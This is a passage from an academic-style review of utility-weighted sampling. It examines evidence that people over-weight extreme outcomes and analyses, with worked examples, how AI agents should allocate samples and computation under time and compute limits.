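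The same combination of over-sampling and noise helps the model explain why one person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In Lieder and colleagues' simulations, simulated people who consider a $2 ticket with an expected value of $1 buy it about half the time. They buy insurance priced at 130 per cent of its expected value about 37 per cent of the time.

People tend to put a higher price on a 40 per cent chance of $2 than on an 80 per cent chance of $1, yet many of them then choose the safer gamble. The model also reproduces this pattern, with simulated people pricing the riskier gamble higher 67 per cent of the time but choosing the safer one 49 per cent of the time. In the model, the difference arises because someone setting a price thinks about how far each prize is from zero, while someone choosing thinks about how far apart the two gambles' results are.

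The model also fails to predict some patterns in people's choices. People often change which of two gambles they prefer when each gamble's chance of winning is cut by the same proportion. They can also prefer gamble A to B and B to C, but C to A. With the parameters from the competition, the model predicts that people in the experiments on these effects would always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. Lieder and colleagues conclude that people also distort probabilities in ways that don't depend on how extreme the outcomes are.

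### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

Extreme outcomes occurred half the time in the door experiments, but catastrophes and jackpots are rare. Psychologists have long known that people who learn from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested how this tendency combines with the tendency to overweight extreme outcomes. They recruited 250 students and excluded nine who often picked a clearly worse door.

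For one group, the risky doors had a 10 per cent chance of winning or losing 40 points and otherwise paid nothing, so the rare outcomes were also the best and worst in the experiment. For the other group, that chance was 90 per cent, so the rare outcome was zero, which was not extreme. Each safe door paid the average value of the risky one. The results are based on the last three blocks. By then, people had had plenty of chances to see the rare outcomes, because they saw what was behind both doors after each choice.

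| Rare outcome | Safe door | Risky door | Risky choices | Prediction from three representative samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big win | +4 | 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | 24.4% | 27% |
| Big loss | −4 | 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | 79.1% | 73% |
| Missing a win | +36 | 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | 91.3% | 73% |
| Escaping a loss | −36 | 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | 6.7% | 27% |

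People mostly behaved as if the rare outcome would not happen, even when it was extreme. They turned down a small chance of winning 40 points about three times out of four, and they usually accepted a small chance of losing 40 points.

A person who recalls only three past results will often behave this way. The chance that three representative samples all miss the big win is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and the person then takes the safe 4 points. The last column of the table gives the predictions for all four cases. In its two-option form, utility-weighted sampling instead predicts that people will gamble about half the time in all four cases. Each safe door gives the average of the risky one, so the risky door's two outcomes get half the samples each, like the win and the loss in the earlier bet.

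Extremity still affected people's choices. They chose a gamble with a rare big win almost 18 percentage points more often than one with a rare escape from a loss. They were also about 12 points less willing to risk a rare big loss than to risk missing a win. If only rarity mattered, the rates in each pair would have been equal. Mason and colleagues conclude that the effects of rarity and extremity add together, and that the effect of rarity is considerably larger.

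The model represents the pull of extremes by giving extreme outcomes a 5 per cent boost to their chance of entering the sample of three. This over-sampling is very modest compared with utility-weighted sampling, which would draw the rare win five times as often as it occurs.

Lieder and colleagues' learning model can accommodate these results if memories fade quickly, because a person may then have forgotten the last big win by the next choice, however strong the memory was at first. But when they fitted the model to the Technion competition's experience-based problems, the best estimate of the forgetting rate was zero.

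The neglect of rare events may also depend on the task. *Extreme Outcomes Accentuate Overweighting of Low Probabilities and Underweighting of High Probabilities* (Leuthold, Mackenzie and Mittelstädt, 2024) reports that people choosing from experience gave low probabilities too much weight, especially when outcomes were extreme. The two studies disagree about how people treat rare events in general, but in both, a rare event carried more weight when it was extreme.

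### When people discount extremes

In some tasks, people give extreme values too little weight. When they judge the average of a set of visual items, they tend to underweight the most unusual ones. The neuroscientists Vincent de Gardelle and Christopher Summerfield described this in 2011 as robust averaging. Summerfield's group later argued that it can improve decisions when the brain's processing is noisy.

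Clarmann von Clarenau, Appelhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Over- and Underweighting of Extreme Values in Decisions from Sequential Samples*, found both overweighting and underweighting of extreme values in one experiment. The 586 participants saw sequences of eight numbers, four in red and four in blue, at about three numbers per second. Some judged whether the average of all eight was above or below the midpoint of the scale. The others judged whether the red or the blue numbers had the higher average.

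The researchers rescaled the numbers so that the lowest possible value was −1, the midpoint was 0 and the highest was 1. Leaving aside a small bias towards larger numbers, they modelled the influence of each number $x$ on the decision as

$$\text{influence} = \text{sign}(x)\,|x|^{k}$$

If $k$ is 1, every number counts in proportion to its distance from the midpoint. People under-weight extremes if $k$ is below 1 and over-weight them if it is above 1. The average $k$ was 0.66 for people who judged a single average and 1.86 for people who compared two colours. On a scale from 1 to 9, a 9 is twice as far from the midpoint as a 7 and should have twice the influence. It had about 1.6 times the influence of a 7 in the averaging task and 3.6 times in the comparison task. Changing the range of the numbers, or making middling numbers more common, had no clear effect on $k$.

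Under-weighting extremes can be rational if noise enters late, when the brain turns the combined evidence into a decision. A $k$ of 0.66 raises the influence of a 6 from 0.25 to 0.40 and leaves that of a 9 at 1. This strengthens the combined evidence but not the noise, so the noise is less likely to change the decision. The drawback is that the brain has to respond more strongly to most of the numbers.

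This only works if the brain has spare capacity. Clarmann von Clarenau and colleagues ran simulations in which every sequence received the same total processing, so that extra weight for one number meant less for the others. Over-weighting extremes then gave the most accurate decisions. They argue that the comparison task is closer to this case, because people must work out which answer each number supports as well as how large it is. Consistent with this, people with noisier decisions under-weighted extremes more strongly in the averaging task and over-weighted them more strongly in the comparison task.

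This explanation is appealing but hard to use for prediction. Clarmann von Clarenau and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine in advance how much of a person's capacity a task will use. If researchers can only tell that a task was demanding after seeing that people over-weighted extremes, people's choices will look rational whether or not they over-weight extremes.

The experiment also showed everyone the same numbers, so it measures how people weight samples rather than which ones come to mind, and is not quite a test of utility-weighted sampling. The rule of one vote per imagined outcome corresponds to $k = 0$. If people applied the same rule to numbers someone else had chosen, they would under-weight the extremes, as they did in the averaging task. The comparison task is harder to explain this way, because people there gave extreme numbers extra weight.

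### Rival explanations

Several theories predict that extreme outcomes have too much influence, but they disagree about what makes an outcome extreme. In utility-weighted sampling, an outcome is more extreme the further it is from a reference point, such as the average result. Alternatively, people may remember only the best and worst outcomes especially well. Holwerda and Newell (2020) set out to distinguish between these ideas in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*

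In the first experiment, 210 students chose between a certain 50 points and a fifty-fifty gamble on 10 or 90. They also chose between other options, whose payoffs were all fairly low for some students and fairly high for the rest. In the strongest version, this shifted the average payoff by about 40 points. When the average is low, 90 stands out more than 10, so it should come to mind more often and people should gamble more. If anything, students gambled slightly less when the average was low. But they did tend to recall first the outcome that was further from the average, as the theory predicts.

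The second experiment, with 130 students, counted against both ideas. Students were more willing to gamble on 70 or 80 points than on 20 or 30. Other options paid 0 or 100, so none of these four outcomes was the best or the worst. If distance from the centre is what matters, widening the gambles to 60 or 90 and 10 or 40 should have strengthened the preference, but it made no detectable difference. *Living near the edge* (Ludvig, Madan and colleagues, 2018) proposes that outcomes close to the best and worst also gain influence. That could explain why students favoured the gamble on 70 or 80, but it is less clear why 60 or 90 was no more attractive.

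Holwerda and Newell's results are a problem for utility-weighted sampling because the theory uses memory to explain choice. Memory and choice may have different causes, or asking people what they remember may draw attention to unusual outcomes. It is also possible that some other feature of the study design hid the effect on choices.

Another explanation does not involve biased memory. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (2021) proposes a direct link between willingness to take risks and prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards. In its simulations, a model that over-weights extreme experiences could also reproduce people's risk preferences, but the prediction-error model did better in a formal comparison.

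No single finding here clearly favours utility-weighted sampling over all its rivals. The door experiments count against theories based only on probability, but they fit several accounts in which extreme outcomes are more noticeable or easier to remember. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier theories explained the patterns in described gambles, including the Allais paradox. They favour utility-weighted sampling largely because they know of no other theory that covers memory, frequency judgements and both kinds of choice.

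The model fits this range of data only if it is adjusted for each dataset. The best-fitting number of samples was four for Madan's door experiments, ten for the competition's described gambles and nine for its experience-based ones. For a related set of door experiments it was two, or one in the learning model, which also had to assume that 64 per cent of choices were random. The number of samples is supposed to reflect how much thinking people can do, and the predicted size of the biases depends on it. Lieder and colleagues accept that, without separate measurements of people's mental resources, the fits show only that the biases could be rational. They suggest measuring how long it takes a person to imagine a single outcome.

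## Should an agent favour extremes more when it has less time?

In Lieder and colleagues' 2018 model, the share of samples that goes to each outcome depends only on the outcome's probability and utility, not on the number of samples, $s$. The model therefore does not imply that people should dwell more on disasters and jackpots when they are in a hurry. However, $s$ does affect how much the extreme outcomes distort the estimate.

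A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1 is worth −1 on average. Someone who uses the model's best distribution imagines the loss in half of their samples on average, however many they draw. Their estimate of the bet's value averages −45 after one sample, −6.5 after five and −3.0 after ten. The average improves because someone who draws more samples is more likely to imagine both outcomes. A hurried person therefore over-weights the loss more, even though they sample it at the same rate.

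### A distribution that depends on the number of samples

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, argue that the sampling distribution should depend on $s$ after all. The 2018 derivation leaves out the bias, which can be large when samples are few, so Nobandegani and colleagues try to minimise bias and variance together. If $d$ is the distance between an outcome's utility and the action's expected utility, their distribution is

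$$q(o) \propto p(o)\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{|d|}{\sqrt{s}}}$$

As the number of samples grows, the second term vanishes and leaves $p(o)\,|d|$, the 2018 distribution. With few samples, the second term has the most effect on outcomes close to the average, so they get a larger share.

Suppose an action has four equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 1, 0.01, −0.01 and −1. Under the new formula, a person with time for one sample should favour each extreme outcome over each ordinary one by about 14 to 1. With 100 samples the ratio is about 32 to 1, and it approaches 100 to 1 as the number of samples grows. So on this account, a person with less time should favour extremes less, although the ratio for these outcomes never falls below 10 to 1.

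### Problems with the proof

The formula's results depend on the units of utility, but they shouldn't, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all four utilities by 100, as in switching from dollars to cents, raises the one-sample ratio from 14:1 to about 71:1. The original units would give the same ratio with 10,000 samples.

The trouble comes from the proof. Nobandegani and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the error instead of the error itself, and the bound holds only if

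$$\int \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}\, d^2\, do \;\ge\; 1$$

They write this in a longer form and call it a mild technical condition. But the left side grows with the square of the units, so changing the units can make the condition hold or fail. For the four outcomes above, the left side is about 0.27 under their one-sample distribution. The proof therefore doesn't cover the ratio of 14 to 1, although it does cover 71 to 1.

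The bound also treats every deviation from the average as adding to the bias, but deviations above and below it can cancel, and in the four-outcome example they cancel completely. Under Nobandegani and colleagues' approximations for bias and variance, the old ratio of 100 to 1 would then give the smallest error for any number of samples.

Those approximations are unreliable when $s$ is small, which is the case the new formula is meant for. The bet has only two outcomes, so the error is easy to calculate exactly. The table gives this error for self-normalised estimates.

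| Share of samples that are losses | Squared error, 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples | Refuses the bet after 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 1,089 | 218 | 109 | 11 | 41% |
| 25% | 2,541 | 159 | 64 | 5 | 37% |
| 50% (2018 model) | 4,961 | 412 | 82 | 4 | 50% |

Nobandegani and colleagues are right that an agent should over-sample extremes less when it can draw fewer samples. Of the three methods, representative sampling has the smallest error with one sample, moderate over-sampling with five or ten, and the 2018 distribution with 100. But their formula barely reflects this. Even for a single sample, it gives the loss a 49 per cent chance of being drawn, compared with 50 per cent in the 2018 model.

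A smaller error doesn't guarantee a better choice either. With one sample, a person could reduce the squared error to 121 by always imagining the win, but would then always take a bet they should refuse. With five samples, the 25 per cent share gives the most accurate estimates in the table but the fewest correct refusals. The case for a weaker tilt under time pressure is therefore based on the accuracy of estimates, and may not apply to decisions.

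### One thought or very many

Nobandegani and colleagues also predict, oddly, that people choosing between a lottery and a guaranteed payment of its average value should behave in much the same way after one sample as after a very large number.

A person choosing between a 10 per cent chance of $100 and a certain $10 may prefer the lottery with two samples but the sure money with one or with very many. Nobandegani and colleagues take the utility of a gain to be the dollar amount raised to the power of 0.85, which makes the lottery slightly worse than the sure $10. Under their formula, the person picks the lottery 39 per cent of the time with one sample, 63 per cent with two, and almost never with very many.

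The reversal comes from ties. A person who draws two samples will often imagine one win and one loss. In the 2018 model these cancel exactly and the person chooses at random, so they pick the lottery 40 per cent of the time overall. The new formula gives the more extreme event slightly more weight in a tie, so the person chooses the lottery after imagining a single win.

This is also how the model, with two samples, reproduces a well-known pattern in which people gamble on small chances of a gain and play safe when a gain is likely, and do the opposite with losses. Lieder and colleagues' model needs random noise in the utilities to do the same. Nobandegani and colleagues report that their model still produces the pattern even if people expect to draw 100 million times as many samples as they do. They consider this a strength because people don't know exactly how many samples they will have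 time to draw. But even a tiny difference in weight will break a tie, so the model may match human choices more because of how it breaks ties than because people adjust their sampling to the time available.

### What deadlines do to people's choices

To test the prediction properly, a researcher would have to control how many outcomes people imagine. Many researchers have instead imposed a deadline, which is much easier, and their results conflict. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli et al., 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5 per cent of the effects and reduced it in the other 61.5 per cent. Some of the disagreement depends on the task. For example, time pressure is more likely to reduce risk-taking when the outcomes are losses, and when people read a description of the odds rather than learn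 them from experience.

Two sets of experiments used almost the same task and got sharply conflicting results. Saqib and Chan (2015), in *Time Pressure Reverses Risk Preferences*, gave people a hypothetical choice between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100, or between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100. People with only seven seconds to decide gambled more on gains and less on losses than people with no limit. In one experiment, with 102 participants, those who had been under time pressure put the chance of winning the $100 at 72 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for the rest. They put the chance of losing $100 at 57 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the rest.

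This looks like hurried people over-weighting the largest outcome, as we would expect from the 2018 model. Saqib and Chan propose instead that people under pressure judge everything against the best possible gain or the worst possible loss. Participants also gave their probabilities after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) found the reverse with real money and about 1,700 people. They compared a seven-second limit with an enforced wait of seven or 20 seconds. People under the time limit gambled less on gains (61 per cent of choices against 67) and more on losses (53 per cent against 46). Their choices were also noisier, which alone would tend to pull both rates towards 50 per cent.

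The enforced wait may matter more than the deadline. One of the four experiments included a third group with no time rule. That group gambled on losses 45 per cent of the time, the same as the group under time pressure, while the group that had to wait did so 40 per cent of the time. *Tempus Fugit* (2013), which used a shorter time limit and no enforced wait, reports that time pressure had no effect on choices about gains and reduced gambling on losses.

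Choices from experience are closer to what the theory describes, because people have to draw on memory. Madan, Spetch and Ludvig found in 2015 that people gambled moderately more under time pressure, whatever the value of the outcomes. In the earlier door experiments, the bias toward extremes led people to gamble more when payoffs were high and less when they were low. If time pressure strengthened that bias, the difference in gambling between high and low payoffs should have grown, and there is no sign that it did.

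Other experiments are harder to interpret. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015) found no effect of time pressure on choices from experience among 49 students. When 40 other students read descriptions of the odds, time pressure reduced gambling on losses from 38 to 32 per cent. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023) asked 38 students to choose between a small and a large stake, each equally likely to be won or lost. The shorter the deadline, the more often they chose the large stake. But the large stake has both the best and the worst outcome, so over-sampling extremes would not by itself make it more attractive.

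A deadline also changes what people take in before they imagine any outcomes. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, tracked the eyes of 26 students who had one second to choose. The students looked at fewer parts of the screen, and for less time. Whether the options were worded as gains or losses affected their choices more than it did without a deadline, although this difference was not statistically significant in a second experiment. Because a deadline changes so much else, choices made under one are weak evidence about how many outcomes people imagine, or which ones.

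### When more thinking is worth its cost

The designer of a machine has to settle how long it should think as well as which outcomes it should imagine. The standard tool is the value of computation, an idea that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in a decision from carrying out a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost. If the agent will act straight after computation $c$, the value is

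$$\text{VOC}(c) = E\!\left[\max_a E[u \mid a, \text{result of } c]\right] - \max_a E[u \mid a] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is what the agent can expect if it picks the best action after it learns the result, and the second is what it can expect if it acts now.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to run a clean-up script. There is a 99 per cent chance that the script is safe, in which case running it is worth 10, and a 1 per cent chance that it wipes a database, which is worth −500. Running it is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 on average, so an agent that acted now would run it. If the agent analysed the script first, it could find out for certain whether the script is safe and run it only if it is, which is worth 9.9 on average. The analysis therefore improves the decision by 5. If the time it takes is worth 2, the analysis has a net value of 3.

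If the database were worth 2,000, running the script would have an expected utility of −10.1, so an agent that acted now would not run it. The analysis would raise the agent's expected utility from 0 to 9.9. The gain would be the same if the database were worth a billion, because the agent would already have decided against running the script and could gain only the benefit of running a harmless one. The value of checking therefore grows with the size of the possible loss up to 990 and then stays constant. Under utility-weighted sampling, however, the share of the agent's thinking spent on the loss keeps growing as the loss does.

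A shorter deadline raises the cost of analysis. If the cost rises from 2 to 6, the analysis is still worth doing for the database worth 2,000 but not for the one worth 500. A hurried agent should therefore skip minor questions and concentrate on major ones, but this doesn't determine how often it should imagine disaster when it considers a major question.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, distinguishes agents that are penalised for each computation from agents with a fixed budget. A penalised agent should stop when no further computation is worth the penalty. An agent with a fixed budget has no reason to leave any of it unused, since another computation can't make its choice worse on average if it uses the result properly. Tuisov also proves that an agent can do very badly by choosing whichever computation gives it the most information, because it may learn a lot about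 which of two options is better when the difference hardly matters.

The simplest way to apply the idea is to ask, before each sample, whether it is worth the time, but this can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the agent has imagined five outcomes, all good, and decides by majority vote. A sixth cannot change the decision, so it seems worthless, although ten more might reveal a serious risk. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), which concerns programs that plan by random simulation, reports that the value of a single sample is often zero for this reason.

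Designers can also build the trade-off into training. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method that rewards a language model for reasoning that makes the right answer more likely and penalises it for every token.

### Deadlines and compute limits

For a person who imagines outcomes one at a time, half the time means half the samples. A computer that runs simulations in parallel faces two separate limits. A latency limit restricts how long the agent may take to respond, and a compute limit restricts how much processing it may use in total. Suppose an agent has $T$ seconds and a compute budget of $B$. Each sample takes $t$ seconds and uses $k$ units of compute, and the machine can run $m$ samples side by side. The number of samples it can draw is then roughly

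$$s = \min\!\left(\frac{B}{k},\; m\left\lfloor \frac{T}{t} \right\rfloor\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of rounds.

For example, an agent might have 20,000 tokens and 30 seconds, with each sample using 1,000 tokens and taking ten seconds. It can draw three samples if it runs them one at a time, or 20 if it can run up to 50 at once, because 20 samples use all its tokens. If the deadline is cut to ten seconds, it can draw only one sample the first way but still 20 the second way. If the right amount of over-sampling depends on the number of samples, $s$, an agent that runs its samples in parallel has no reason to change it for the shorter deadline. It would have a reason if its token budget were halved, because it could then draw only ten samples.

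An agent with little time may even do better to start more simulations. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how good each of their attempts at a problem would be and how long it would take. Their method penalises compute and latency separately. When the latency penalty is high, it launches more attempts in parallel and abandons some early, to improve the chance that a good one finishes quickly. When the compute penalty is high, it drops weak attempts and starts new ones only if they are likely to be worth the compute. The method samples attempts at an answer rather than imagined outcomes, but the same trade-off applies to both.

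The two limits can also call for different strategies, as Zhang (2026) shows with a made-up example in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*. Four blocks of text arrive a second apart. A question about them follows after four seconds, and the answer is due half a second later. A program can index every block as it arrives, which takes a total of 3.25 seconds of processor time and always meets the deadline. Or it can guess the question in advance, which takes 1.75 seconds if the guess is right and misses the deadline if it is wrong. With 3.5 seconds of processor time available, indexing is the better choice. With the same deadline but only 2.75 seconds of processor time, the program doesn't have enough to build the full index, and guessing becomes the best of the strategies Zhang lists.

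Running samples in parallel also has limits. *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that a parallel job takes as long as its slowest part, so one disaster that takes a long time to think through can delay a whole batch. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) therefore measures a language model's latency by the number of tokens on its longest line of reasoning rather than the total. Outside tools can also be the bottleneck. In *Timely Machine* (2026), the number of rounds an agent can complete with a slow tool is roughly its time budget divided by the time per call. An agent with one minute and a tool that takes 20 seconds per call gets about three rounds, however fast it generates text.

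Hardware also affects how long simulations take. *HyP-DESPOT* (2018), a planning program that runs many simulations on graphics processors, loses time when some simulations take longer than others. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), on real-time planning for self-driving cars, describes a related slowdown, in which a graphics processor has to run each branch in turn when simulations in a group follow different steps. A batch that mixes ordinary drives with crashes could therefore run more slowly than a batch of ordinary drives.

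An agent may not know in advance how many samples it will get. *SquidAgent* notes that language models are bad at predicting how long they will take, because they tend to give the time a human engineer would need. It has them predict the number of output tokens instead, which indicates relative running time fairly well for a given model and settings.

Under a tight deadline, a parallel agent mainly loses the chance to use early results to choose later samples. With 30 seconds, the agent that can run 50 samples at once could spend its 20 samples in three rounds. If the first round turned up a possible disaster, the agent could use the second to estimate how likely that disaster is. With ten seconds, it has to choose all 20 samples before seeing any results.

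## When does over-sampling extremes improve a machine's choice, and when does it make it worse?

Over-sampling a possible disaster helps an agent if the disaster should change its decision, but it can deter the agent from a good action if the risk is worth taking. With the simplest version of utility-weighted sampling, a small change to an example can take the agent from choosing almost perfectly to choosing poorly.

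### One disaster, two decisions

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. It can run a routine clean-up, which is worth 1 if all goes well, or an urgent repair, which is worth 2,000. Either job has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying irreplaceable data, an outcome worth −10⁹. Doing nothing is worth 0. The risk alone lowers the expected utility of each job by 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000, so

$$E[u \mid \text{clean-up}] = 0.999999 \times 1 - 1{,}000 \approx -999$$

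$$E[u \mid \text{repair}] = 0.999999 \times 2{,}000 - 1{,}000 \approx +1{,}000$$

The agent should skip the clean-up and carry out the repair.

The clean-up has the same odds and stakes as the motorcycle ride without a helmet, so the disaster again makes up 99.9 per cent (1,000/1,001) of the utility-weighted samples. Drawing one of these samples almost always makes the agent refuse, whereas drawing one representative sample almost never does.

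For the repair, probability times size of utility is still 1,000 for the disaster but 2,000 for success, so two-thirds of the samples are successes. An agent that draws one sample makes the right choice 67 per cent of the time. With three samples it goes ahead if at least two are successes, which has a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{20}{27} \approx 74\%$$

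The same calculation for five samples gives 192/243, or 79 per cent. The agent would need nearly 50 samples to be right 99 per cent of the time.

| Samples | Correctly refuses the clean-up | Correctly does the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 representative | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| 5 representative | 0.0005% | 99.9995% |
| 1 utility-weighted | 99.9% | 67% |
| 3 utility-weighted | over 99.99% | 74% |
| 5 utility-weighted | over 99.99% | 79% |

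Over-sampling extreme outcomes helps when a rare outcome makes the best choice the opposite of what the common outcomes suggest. When the common outcomes already suggest the best choice, over-sampling mostly gives the agent more chances to choose wrongly.

A wrong choice in either job lowers expected utility by about 1,000. With one utility-weighted sample, the agent loses on average about 1 per clean-up decision and 333 per repair decision. With one representative sample, it loses about 999 per clean-up decision and almost nothing per repair decision. Representative sampling does better overall only if more than about three-quarters of the decisions are like the repair.

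An agent that samples representatively gets the repair right only because it never samples the disaster. Drawing more samples can make its choices worse. If it draws 499,999, it has a 39 per cent chance of drawing at least one disaster, and a single one is enough to make the average negative. It is then right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with almost always after one sample.

Under utility-weighted sampling, a larger benefit can increase the average loss because each wrong refusal forfeits more. If the repair were worth 10,000, one sample would lead to the right choice 91 per cent of the time, but each wrong refusal would forfeit 9,000. The average loss would rise from 333 to 818, and it would approach 1,000 as the benefit grew further.

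The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because the agent is still trying to find out whether the disaster outweighs the benefit.

### What known probabilities add

Unlike most people, a machine may have exact probabilities, for example from a simulator with stated failure rates. It can then use exact importance weights without dividing by their sum.

For the repair, the products of probability and size add up to 3,000. With exact weights, each sampled success counts as +3,000 and each disaster as −3,000. Two-thirds of the samples are successes, so the estimates average

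$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

which is the true value. A self-normalised estimate from one sample is 2,000 two-thirds of the time and −10⁹ the rest of the time, so it averages about −333 million. Exact weights remove this enormous bias.

The weights make no difference to the agent's decision. Every sample still counts for the same amount, either for or against, so the estimate is positive exactly when successes outnumber disasters. A person could use the same tally without knowing the weights, and both would be right 67, 74 or 79 per cent of the time with one, three or five samples, respectively.

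The repair also shows that a more accurate estimate can lead to worse choices. An estimate from one representative sample has a variance of about a trillion. With utility-weighted sampling and exact weights, the variance is 8 million, 125,000 times smaller. But the exact-weight estimate has the wrong sign a third of the time, while the representative one almost never does.

Leaving out the weights would be much worse. A plain average of utility-weighted samples is very negative if even one is a disaster, so with five samples the agent would carry out the repair only when all five were successes, which happens 13 per cent of the time.

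Using exact weights with the ideal distribution is somewhat artificial, because the agent has to add up every outcome's contribution to find the 3,000. Owen (2025) notes in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* that the ideal distribution is mainly useful as a guide for choosing a practical one. For example, an agent that knows the probability of each outcome but not its utility might imagine success and disaster equally often. With exact weights, each success in the repair example then counts as about +4,000 and each disaster as −2,000, so two successes outweigh three disasters.

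With five samples, this even split leads to the right choice 81 per cent of the time for the repair and 97 per cent for the clean-up. The remaining mistakes happen when the agent draws too many samples of one kind by chance, which it can prevent by fixing how many it draws of each.

### Sorting outcomes into classes

Stratification means dividing the possible outcomes into classes, evaluating each class separately, and combining the results according to the probability of each class. If class $k$ has probability $P_k$ and the average utility of the samples from it is $\bar{u}_k$, the estimate is

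$$\hat{U} = \sum_k P_k\,\bar{u}_k$$

For the clean-up and the repair, the agent needs only two classes, success and disaster, and one evaluation of each. Its estimates are then exact (−999 and +1,000 to the nearest whole number), and it makes the right choice both times, which utility-weighted sampling cannot do reliably even with five evaluations.

Lieder and colleagues mention in a footnote that people often simplify decisions similarly, by dividing the outcomes into chunks, such as a stock going up or down. They treat this as a shortcut people use rather than as part of the problem itself. But if an agent can list the relevant outcomes and their probabilities, stratification is the obvious method, and there is little reason to sample at random. The case for over-sampling is stronger when outcomes are too varied or numerous to list.

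Outcomes within a class can differ a lot. Suppose losing the data reduces utility by 10⁸ nine times out of ten and by 9.1 × 10⁹ the tenth time, so the average loss is still 10⁹. An agent that evaluates the disaster class once will probably imagine the milder version, and so again overlook the rare outcome that should change its mind. It will then put the risk at 100 instead of 1,000. If the job is worth 500, the agent will estimate its value at +400 and go ahead, although its expected utility is −500.

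The remedy is to draw more samples from classes whose outcomes vary widely. For a fixed total, the estimate has the least variance when the number of samples from each class is proportional to

$$P_k\,\sigma_k$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the utilities within the class. In this example the disaster class has a standard deviation of 2.7 billion, which multiplied by one in a million is 2,700. If the value of a successful job varied with a standard deviation of 100, the agent should draw 27 samples of the disaster for every success. So a stratified method may also over-sample the extremes heavily. The difference is that the agent decides the split in advance and knows that it will consider both classes.

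The number of classes is a more serious limit. *Careful Sample Placement*, a chapter on computer graphics, explains that dividing each of $D$ variables into $S$ ranges takes $S^D$ samples to cover every combination. If an agent's plan depends on ten components, each of which may work, work badly or fail, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The usual compromise is to stratify only the variables that matter most.

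An agent can also combine stratification with importance sampling. Haugh (2017) describes this combination as particularly powerful in *Further Variance Reduction Methods*. *Importance Sampling and Stratification for Value-at-Risk* applies it to banks' portfolios, where large losses are rare and each valuation takes a lot of computation because a portfolio may hold many instruments. The method uses an approximation to the loss to decide where to sample. An AI agent could similarly make a quick guess at the damage in each scenario and save detailed simulation for the scenarios that look worst.

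### Separate estimates for gains and losses

A machine that knows only relative probabilities can still use self-normalised estimates, which can be more accurate than exact-weight estimates even when the machine could use either. Luo, Bai and colleagues note in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* that the reduction in variance often outweighs the bias. For the repair, the best self-normalised method has about half the variance of the best exact-weight method when there are many samples.

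But there is a limit to how accurate a self-normalised estimate can be. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, show that with $s$ samples its expected squared error is at least approximately

$$\frac{1}{s}\Big(E\big[\,|u(o)-E[u]|\,\big]\Big)^2$$

where the averages are over the true probabilities. The approximation is good when $s$ is large. For the repair, outcomes are about 2,000 away from the expected utility on average, so the typical error is at least $2{,}000/\sqrt{s}$. Estimating the repair's value of 1,000 to within about 10 per cent takes some 400 samples, even with the best possible importance distribution.

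The limit exists because a self-normalised estimate is a fraction, and the agent uses the same samples for the numerator and the denominator. It needs outcomes that contribute a lot to the expected utility to estimate the numerator well, but typical outcomes to estimate the denominator, which is the sum of the weights. If the typical outcomes are not the ones that contribute most, no single sampling distribution is good for both.

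Exact weights avoid the fraction, but they have a limit of their own when an action has both good and bad outcomes. In the repair example, every sample counts as either +3,000 or −3,000, and the estimate depends on how many of each the agent happens to draw. Owen and Zhou found a way past this in 2000, which is to estimate gains and losses separately and subtract. Let $u_+$ be the utility of an outcome if it is a gain and zero otherwise, and let $u_-$ be the size of the loss if it is a loss and zero otherwise. Then

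$$E[u] = E[u_+] - E[u_-]$$

The agent draws some samples in proportion to $p(o)\,u_+(o)$ to estimate the average gain, and others in proportion to $p(o)\,u_-(o)$ to estimate the average loss. In the ideal case, each estimate is exact after one sample.

The job worth 500, with its mild and severe data losses, shows how this works. The ideal distribution for losses draws the severe one 91 per cent of the time and the mild one 9 per cent. With exact weights, a severe loss counts as

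$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.91} \times 9.1 \times 10^9 = 1{,}000$$

and a mild loss counts as

$$\frac{9 \times 10^{-7}}{0.09} \times 10^8 = 1{,}000$$

Whichever loss the agent imagines, it gets the correct average loss of 1,000. One sample of the gains gives 500, so the agent refuses the job. It uses the same number of evaluations as the two-class method, which chose wrongly when it sampled the mild loss.

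The agent can't achieve this perfection in practice, because calculating the 91 and 9 per cent again requires knowing the average loss. But its error shrinks towards zero as it gets closer to the ideal distributions.

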